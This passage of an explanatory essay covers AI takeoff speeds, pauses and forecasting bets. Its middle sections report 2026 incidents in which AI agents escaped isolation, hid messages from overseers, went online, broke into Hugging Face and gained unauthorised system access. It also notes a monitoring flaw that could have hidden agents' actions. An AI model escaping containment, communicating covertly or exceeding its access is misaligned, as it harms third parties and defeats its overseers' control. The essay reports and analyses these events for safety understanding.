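When AI agents work alone, their results have been more modest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit of research. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. A further 1 percent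 improvement took a person about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. Six AI models each had a budget of up to $10,000, enough for about a 4 percent improvement at the human price, but they made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so few easy improvements were left.

Progress could also speed up and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls only from 2 units to 1.01, so training becomes about twice as efficient. Chips could be another bottleneck, since a million AI researchers would have to share the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024.

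A bottleneck that delays superintelligence gives alignment researchers more time. But Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely at first to speed up work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then become very good at making training cheaper while remaining poor at the judgement that conceptual research needs. In that case, AI would help least with the serial part of alignment just as the deadline approached.

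### Whether AI labour can replace serial time

A thousand copies of an AI, like a thousand extra employees, can help with parallel work. An AI that thinks faster than a person can also shorten serial work. If it thought 50 times faster and was good enough at research, it could do 25 years of human thinking in six months.

Some serial work consists of waiting, though. If 2 of the 25 years were spent waiting for training runs and experiments that nobody could speed up, the project would still take about two and a half years (2 + 23/50 ≈ 2.5), more than twice as long as the 13-month takeoff.

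Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar argument about improving a robot factory. Engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, and adding workers doesn't remove those rounds. An accurate enough simulator could let the engineers test many changes at once. The article therefore treats the means of dividing and coordinating research as a separate input from research effort, and says the scarcer of the two limits progress. Teams of AI agents are one such means, because they let a single project use more computing power at once.

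Alignment researchers have started to build teams of this kind. Chen and colleagues had AI agents repair ten known failures in small models and, for comparison, collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method but couldn't revise it after seeing results. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, and on average they overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

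Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the agents could learn from their results and the winning method was the best of about 150. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. For this kind of problem, people may be more useful for choosing what to measure than for suggesting what to try.

The agents mostly succeeded by running many quick experiments and sharing the results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read one another's findings, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap to a perfect sycophancy score instead of 23 percent, though this was a single run. Their ideas were seldom new, and 98 percent of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on published work. Agents could produce more original methods if a judge rejected the familiar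 ones, but in later audits the original method did much better against power-seeking and worse against sycophancy. This is good evidence that AI can take over parallel alignment work where success is easy to measure, but it is little evidence about whether AI can supply the new concepts that Soares thinks are missing.

The agents also benefited from fast feedback, because each training run took about half an hour. The five agents tried about 150 methods, or roughly 30 rounds each. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked on its own for a week, 30 rounds would take about seven months. In the 13-month takeoff, software efficiency would have quadrupled by then, and the agents would be repairing an obsolete system. Chen and colleagues expect capabilities research to get easier feedback, so they worry that alignment could keep improving and still fall behind. They suggest training models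 to predict which experiments will work, and looking for short tests that predict the results of long ones. Both would save serial time if the predictions were accurate.

### Months now against months later

Building powerful AI sooner to get a longer takeoff makes most sense if alignment researchers need powerful AIs to experiment on. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives two main reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI comes early. In 2023 only a handful of companies led the field, all Western and most at least officially concerned about safety, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger and more varied group could later. Waiting might also create a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities once developers used it.

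One commenter replied that companies can choose whether to accelerate, but can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and acceleration reduces the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. The average chance of survival is then 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it. But this advantage depends almost entirely on the invented 50 percent figure. If acceleration raised the chance only to 6 percent, the two policies would be equally good. Another commenter pointed out that chips depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so governments might be able to slow the growth of computing power as well, which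 would prevent much of the overhang.

A third commenter estimated that, if better chips and better algorithms contribute about equally to progress, a six-month pause might gain six months of research time with today's AI but lose three months with more powerful AI later, as developers caught up using the chips that had accumulated. By that estimate, the pause is worthwhile unless a month with the later AI is worth more than two months with today's.

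A later month might easily be worth that much for experiments on powerful models. One reader of the 2023 argument put it at ten times the value of an earlier month, because alignment research had seemed stuck before GPT-3.5. At that rate, the pause gains 6 units of research and loses 30. For serial work that doesn't need a powerful model, a month is worth the same whenever it comes, so the pause gains a net three months. Theorists might also learn from stronger models, making their later months somewhat more valuable. But someone who agrees with Soares that theory is the bottleneck should still want the pause, unless those models make theorists more than twice as productive.

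## Whether developers and governments would use the extra time

A longer takeoff helps only if people change their plans when weaker systems go wrong. A company could know how to make its next AI safe with two years of work and still skip that work because it feared a rival would finish first.

### How a warning shot could help

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that could prompt a response. Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear power needs extensive safety measures, and an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl could persuade people that AI does too. Voters might then demand rules, and customers might avoid the company responsible. A gradual takeoff would also give outsiders time to notice that a project looked unsafe and to impose controls on it.

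Legal liability could have a similar effect without public alarm. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident from 10 to 2 percent. It prevents $160 million of damage on average, so a company that would have to pay for the accident has a reason to buy it. But liability works poorly for the largest accidents. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage goes bankrupt after paying a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company reason to spend only about a tenth of what the risk would justify on precautions. Nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Liability can therefore make developers fix small failures, but it helps with the largest ones only if the same fixes prevent both.

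### How the warnings could fail

People might also get used to AI. Each year that AI improves without a catastrophe makes the warnings look more alarmist, which is partly reasonable, since an uneventful year is some evidence of safety. People would also check AI's work less. If they came to trust it the way they trust a calculator, they could miss occasional errors that mattered. By then they might also depend on AI too much to stop using it. Societies have given up technologies before, but mostly when the harm was obvious or they lost little by stopping.

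Harms describes something like this in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to work as a "fire alarm" or to make most of the people building AI change course. He also quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a president's advisers arguing over a dangerous AI. The cautious side wins, but foreign spies eventually steal a copy, and people who are more reckless run it.

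The comparison with particle colliders and atomic bombs suggests that people may find it easier to halt a project with a clear threshold than one whose risk grows slowly. Suppose a company refuses to take any step it thinks has more than a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. It would reject one large step with a 20 percent chance but accept twenty small steps with a 1.1 percent chance each, which together carry about the same risk (1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 0.20).

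There is little historical evidence on whether developers and governments would use the extra time. Physicists investigated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists examined similar fears about CERN's experiments. Both groups got reassuring answers and the projects continued, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped if the answers had been less clear.

### The attack on Hugging Face

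In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. OpenAI described the break-in the next month in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents in training were supposed to work separately and, for many tasks, without internet access. In May, some of them found ways to leave one another messages and to get online. An internal team noticed some of this late that month.

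The agents' activity caused an outage in one of the company's internal services on 4 July. The security team repaired the service and removed the messages, but the leaders didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI then restarted its tests of how well its models could break into computer systems. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, so they looked for the answers elsewhere.

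Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents' scores on the test did not improve. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

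OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", but the first warning had come about six weeks earlier, when somebody saw agents doing forbidden things and the news didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. The company already used software to monitor the models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It later found that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The case fits the doubtful account well, because people had enough time and much of the technology they needed but didn't recognise the emergency.

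### What the companies did next

OpenAI's response to the attack itself fits the hopeful account better. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and the hold was still in place on 26 August. Smaller training runs continued, as did other research and work on products, Fortune (2026) reports.

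On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to OODA Loop, most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

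In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot. The incident was much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI stopped more work in response, including reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Work resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If people at OpenAI had been growing used to such incidents, the company should have reacted less strongly to the second one.

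| Pause in 2026 | Length | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Securing research systems and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs to test safeguards and collect evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation |
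| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Attacking its own defences and repairing them |

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of alignment itself delaying a product. Still, a company that withholds a model from the public can keep using it and training its successors, so a delayed release doesn't necessarily delay the takeoff.

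OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. Four months after the attack, the company had evidently not returned to its old routine.

### Whether written thresholds work

Developers can set a written threshold for acting on a danger that grows slowly. Several companies have done so, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a worrying ability appears before adequate safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, even if nobody plans to release it.

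That rule made a difference in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It then applied its strictest security requirements to work involving Astra and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Many Astra training runs and tests had to wait until they met the new standard. The forbidden messages in May had not crossed any threshold that required anyone to act. The threshold argument predicts both outcomes, but they come from one company in one summer, and the attack in July had already made everyone there more alert.

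OpenAI has since proposed many more thresholds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. In the example of the twenty small steps, somebody would have to assess the risk twenty times. This would help only if the assessor considered how the risks added up, since each step would still look acceptable on its own. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power.

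A company can also remove thresholds it sets for itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations, although a board committee oversees those decisions. Anthropic did pause some training a few months after dropping its pledge, so a company may stop without a promise. But that pause was partial and lasted only weeks. The pledge mattered most for a long and expensive pause, when a company would be most tempted to continue development.

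### How much time the pauses gained

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about a fifth of a doubling if the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months. The world gained less time than this if other companies kept going. Suppose the leading company is 10 days ahead of its nearest rival and stops for 25 days. The rival reaches the next level of ability first, only 10 days later than the leader would have. In general, one company's pause delays the most advanced AI by the length of the pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter.

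This is a good reason for companies to want to stop together. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An outside evaluator may usefully catch a company ignoring its own warnings, but this doesn't slow anyone down unless somebody acts on the findings.

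Companies also spent most of the pauses on security rather than alignment. During the 11 days in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. The company repaired these and now trains its most advanced models without internet access. The search was worthwhile, but it also showed that the repairs after July had been incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, reviewing OpenAI's internal systems separately, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training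 after security overhaul* (2026) appeared in October.

The available figures for staff and spending also mostly concern security:

- Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. It also gave security and safeguard work to researchers who normally handle the first stage of training, and its product teams stopped developing new features.
- OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models used to run.
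- OpenAI said it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but gave no numbers.

Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers is weaker evidence that warning shots prompt action than it seems. Gizmodo points out that the company began moving them in early April, about when it decided not to release its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns. That was three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so Anthropic was responding to what a model could do, not to the attack. The effort took priority over other work "(including research) where necessary", so it may also have displaced some alignment research.

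OpenAI's pause could also have interrupted alignment research, because alignment experiments need the same models and computers as other research. The company gave safety and alignment work priority in moving projects to its new secure systems, which suggests that some of this work had been waiting. Alignment researchers therefore don't gain a full day of work for each day of a pause. If a 14-day pause kept them away from their models for the first 10 days, they would gain only four days of experiments, although theorists could work throughout.

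The companies did change how they train models. OpenAI began to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority. It also applies its main alignment methods at more stages of training. Anthropic removed or repaired training environments that encouraged misbehaviour. Most of these measures address the behaviour that had just caused trouble, though OpenAI says it also wants general methods for failures it hasn't foreseen. Anthropic reported that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in its incidents, and that some of the remedies become harder as models advance.

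Security work can still help alignment researchers indirectly, since they need a safe place to study dangerous models. It would protect people less from an AI that had learned to evade it.

### What governments did

Members of Congress introduced a bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down autonomous AI systems at will, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*. In mid-September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that the effort stalled.

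The most drastic proposal came later that month from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bills would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. They would also pause the training and modification of any AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the department had its staff and had written its safety rules. Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Neither bill had become law when The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* described them in November.

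President Trump opposed slowing AI down. His administration treats AI as a race against China, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the same day six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. They had promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, so it doesn't address the fear that a rival will continue while others stop.

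The politics shifted in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The summer's incidents don't account for all of this, because the question combined AI with data centres, and much of the anger about data centres concerns electricity bills and noise. Voters with those complaints haven't necessarily thought about alignment.

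Some of the new activity addresses the danger more directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new bipartisan House caucus that plans to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and advise Congress on them. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to widen the reporting of safety incidents and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Such audits would let officials see an intelligence explosion beginning. But Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to her changes by the start of December, and Trump would still be president when the new Congress met in January.

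The companies stopped some work within days or weeks, but the federal government had put no binding limit on the pace of AI development more than four months after the attack. That delay would use up about a third of a 13-month takeoff, though it would hardly matter in one lasting ten years.

### What a larger warning shot might change

A worse accident would probably produce a stronger response. The agents in July stole some code and data but hurt nobody, and most voters had no reason to feel threatened. If agents had shut down hospitals for a week, Trump might have found it harder to leave safety to the companies, and the companies might have welcomed rules that bound their rivals too.

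However, stopping would also be harder by then. OpenAI could pause training for two weeks and keep selling its products. If hospitals, banks and armies depended on a model, its developer could hardly switch it off for a year. A government might even respond to an accident by speeding up AI development, if it concluded that AI was a powerful weapon and that a rival country would soon have one. We can't tell from the events of 2026 which effect would be stronger, because no one had to decide whether to pause for long enough to lose the lead.

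OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some training time, and OpenAI reacted more broadly to its second incident than to its first. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that companies will never stop voluntarily. But OpenAI also missed a warning in May and still had serious weaknesses to find in September, so these events also suggest that a warning isn't always enough.

A larger warning shot may also never come. The July agents left a trail of messages and caused an outage before they attacked anyone. An AI that waited until it could win would give people much less to respond to, however much time they had.

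## Bets and predictions that test the two views

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to look for predictions about the next five years on which they differed, hoping to learn whose picture of AI progress was better. They struggled to find any. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander explains that Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects the same until everybody suddenly dies, so the two worlds would look alike until then.

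### Why they found it hard to bet

Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. They included fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect to see many such programmers, and he didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

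The remaining option was a bet on the economy. Christiano offered a 25 percent chance that automation would produce four consecutive years of real growth above 10 percent before 2045. Four years of 10 percent growth would increase output by about 46 percent, so this threshold is easier to reach than the four-year doubling in his output test. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the end of the world was too close for four such years to happen first. Christiano admitted that a bet that pays out just before the world ends is unsatisfying.

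Yudkowsky also makes few confident predictions about the near future. He said it would be very hard to find an event within the next five years that he thought 75 percent likely and Christiano thought only 25 percent likely. If the future is hard to predict, he is right to spread his probabilities widely, but this also means he can't lose badly on any one question.

Each year without a jump is weak evidence for the gradualist view. Suppose one person gives a jump a 10 percent chance each year and another gives it 1 percent. A year without a jump is slightly more likely on the second view (99 percent against 90). After five such years, an observer who started out thinking the two views equally likely would give the first about a 38 percent chance. Gradualists can therefore gain credibility slowly as long as no jump occurs, while people who expect a jump would gain most of theirs when it happens,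 which may be too late to matter.

### The Olympiad bet

The one bet Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to make was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. In November 2021, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or higher. Christiano started at 4 percent, then went up to 8 percent after looking through ten past exams. He could imagine a very impressive theorem-proving program passing two of them, and four more looked tough but possible.

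Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms in February 2022:

- An AI built before the contest wins gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16.
- An AI solves the hardest problem, usually the sixth, under the same conditions. Christiano gave this less than 4 percent. Yudkowsky gave no number.
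- A silver or bronze medal would not count for either man. Christiano thought this much likelier than gold, at perhaps 20 percent.

Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning does. He didn't think it would be much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

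In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced language models that had solved five of the six problems. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers, according to the announcement that Willison quotes. Google's best system a year earlier had scored 28 and took more time than contestants are allowed.

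Shortly before the exam, Manifold's public betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45 percent. Christiano had posted there that he would concede if an AI answered enough problems fully correctly within the time limits, without its developers adjusting it after seeing the questions. According to a comment beneath his original post, the market later resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

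Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), thought the outcome was less clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it. But Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that problem, so it can't be used to compare their forecasts.

Before the exam, Christiano had said that public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He attributed his very low early estimates partly to people's tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in their own field (he is a former contestant) and partly to Yudkowsky's choice of the question on which they differed most. He had worried mainly that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in a lucky year, and he thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. Language models won gold in what was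 a lucky year, though they failed on a hard combinatorics problem.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that AI systems were lucky with that year's problems. On a difficulty scale devised by the coach of the American team, the five solved problems ranged from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and an earlier specialised system had solved one rated 40. The gold medal therefore didn't show a new ability. It did show that language models had become more reliable, since each got only one submission and made no logical slips. The failure on the sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress. With two or three problems rated around 35, the exam would have tested AI much better, and Christiano might have won his bet.

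Other people argued that the result was on trend. A comment headed *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from OpenAI's o3, which could do 20-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. The commenter assumes that task length doubles every three months and counts nine months of progress, three since o3's release and six because laboratories' unreleased models are ahead of their released ones. Three doublings give 160 minutes, while contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. If the doubling time is four months, the answer is about 95 minutes, still just enough. Without the six months of unreleased progress, it is only 34 to 40 minutes, depending on the doubling time. The calculation shows that a smooth trend can be made to fit the result, but it appeared after the result was known.

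Forecasters had been much less certain beforehand. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. The median moved 14 years earlier in one year, so the forecasts changed far more abruptly than the progress they described.

### How far one result should move an observer

Yudkowsky gave gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold medal doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky. Christiano described this as one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1, because both men thought no gold was the more likely outcome.

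| Initial trust in Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's | After a gold medal | After no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 30% | 46% | 28% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |

An undecided observer would need five independent results of this size, all in Yudkowsky's favour, to become more than 95 percent confident in him.

Even the figures in the table are too large for judging theories of takeoff. One commenter, noting that neither man had spent long on the question, would have changed their relative standing by about 5 percent instead of doubling it. Christiano agreed that this was reasonable. Two people can disagree about school mathematics for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as how they remember the exam. If only a tenth of the gap between 8 and 16 percent came from their views on takeoff, those views alone would imply 11.6 and 12.4 percent. The ratio would then be 1.07, and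 the undecided observer would move from 50 to just under 52 percent.

They also weren't predicting quite the same event. Yudkowsky had said the ability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano later said he would probably have given 10 percent if developers had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems, which would reduce the ratio from 2 to 1.6.

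Yudkowsky deserves some credit for doubling a forecast that was too low, but the bet is weak evidence for a jump. After the result, one commenter said they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky had made a bolder prediction in his 2008 blog post *My Childhood Role Model*, that an improving AI should spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it quickly. He argued that people exaggerate the distance between a village idiot and Einstein because they usually compare humans only with other humans. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point.

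Contest mathematics fits this fairly well. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that AI went from 12 percent on the AIME, an American exam for strong students, to Olympiad gold in about 15 months. Another estimates that about 20 of America's 17 million high school students are at gold level. Chess programs, by contrast, took decades of gradual improvement to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion.

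METR's measurements cover more kinds of work, mostly in software. GPT-4, released in March 2023, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested three years later, that task length was at least 16 hours. Three years is quick for most technologies but much longer than the hours or days in the most extreme takeoff scenarios. It is also close to the two years that Yudkowsky had been willing to call a "foom", so the prediction is too vague for these measurements to confirm or refute.

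The scale fits current AI poorly, because an AI can be near Einstein's end at one task and nearer the other end at the next. The 2025 Olympiad problem that people found easiest was about lines covering a triangle of points. People can see the crucial step almost at once, but Epoch AI notes that the models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. An AI with such uneven skills will take longer to pass through the human range than its best skill suggests.

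### The economy and earlier technologies

Christiano's output test remains unresolved because the world economy has not yet doubled within four years or within one. When Alexander wrote about the debate in 2022, Metaculus gave a 69 percent chance that the four-year doubling would come first. That figure had fallen by about 4 percent after Yudkowsky and Christiano argued. Alexander also reports a small survey in which readers placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7. Readers evidently found Yudkowsky persuasive, though no new evidence about the economy had appeared.

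AI companies' revenue gives an earlier hint than world output. In December 2024, a forecaster at the AI blog Planned Obsolescence made predictions for the end of 2025 that proved somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue. This supports Christiano a little, because he expects AI to make a lot of money before it becomes superintelligent. A reader who reread part of the 2021 transcript thought Christiano looked mildly better for the same reason, though Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions. Large revenues are also compatible with Yudkowsky's view, provided they remain small compared with the world economy.

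AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty trends from the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the George Washington Bridge.

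So large jumps happen, but not often. If each trend covered about 100 years, ten events in forty trends would mean one per trend every 400 years, or a chance of about 2.5 percent in any decade. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers were looking for jumps and studied many of the trends because someone had suggested one. By this standard, Christiano's estimate for a true jump in AI, below 10 percent on most definitions, is not too low.

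However, a century of progress is too high a threshold for AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so a century of progress would be about 1,400 points, while the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41. A jump of two years' progress would be about 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That would be trivial by the standards of bridges and telegraphs, but it could leave safety researchers facing a system very unlike the one they had studied.

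People also disagree about which past events were jumps. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo was one. In a later part of their 2021 discussion, he and Christiano were still arguing about how big a jump it was, and Christiano asked him what he thought a graph of chess programs' quality over time would look like. A bet on future progress would need very exact terms if they couldn't agree about a graph of past progress.

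### Smooth on one graph, abrupt on another

The early GPT models caused a similar argument. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the 2021 discussion, showed that the models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have said in advance which score on that measure would make a model useful. Alexander illustrates how steady growth can have sudden effects by imagining an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

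Yudkowsky called the gradualist argument something of a shell game, because gradualists point to a smooth measure and then predict smooth changes in abilities that the measure doesn't track. Christiano answered that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose. This offer is fair, but it requires Yudkowsky to choose a benchmark.

AI's record in 2026 can be made to support either view. According to Epoch's data from September 2026, its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose by 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Progress sped up in 2024 to nearly twice its earlier rate, but the index has not jumped since.

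The ARC-AGI-3 test looks very different over part of the same period. It consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. These are the best results that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has published for comparable conditions:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Score as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
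| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

Judged by scores alone, AI went from almost complete failure to majority success in about six months. The last column converts each score p, treated as a probability, into odds, p/(1 − p). The odds roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September, so the trend is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Neither graph is wrong, but the straight line has only three points and I chose the scale after seeing them.

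Someone forecasting in March would have had one data point and no reason to expect that slope. In "Yudkowsky and Christiano," Yudkowsky says he is sure that after any fast takeoff, people will be able to find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. A smooth curve helps researchers prepare only if they can predict it beforehand. Test conditions also matter, since Astra scored 99.9 percent the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

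METR's task horizons showed the steadiest trend of any measure for years, but they can no longer distinguish another doubling from a large jump. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a model that could manage 20-hour tasks and one that could manage 2,000-hour tasks might both appear as "at least 16".

The most direct evidence of a break in the trend comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that two models had exceeded its trend for cyber tasks. Two models are too few to show whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend. If it was a jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher level, but if the trend has steepened, they should keep moving further above the old line.

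### Observations that would still separate the views

Four years of automation driving economic growth above 10 percent would be strong evidence for Christiano's view. If AI became able to do most jobs while the economy still grew at 3 to 5 percent, that would fit Yudkowsky's expectations much better.

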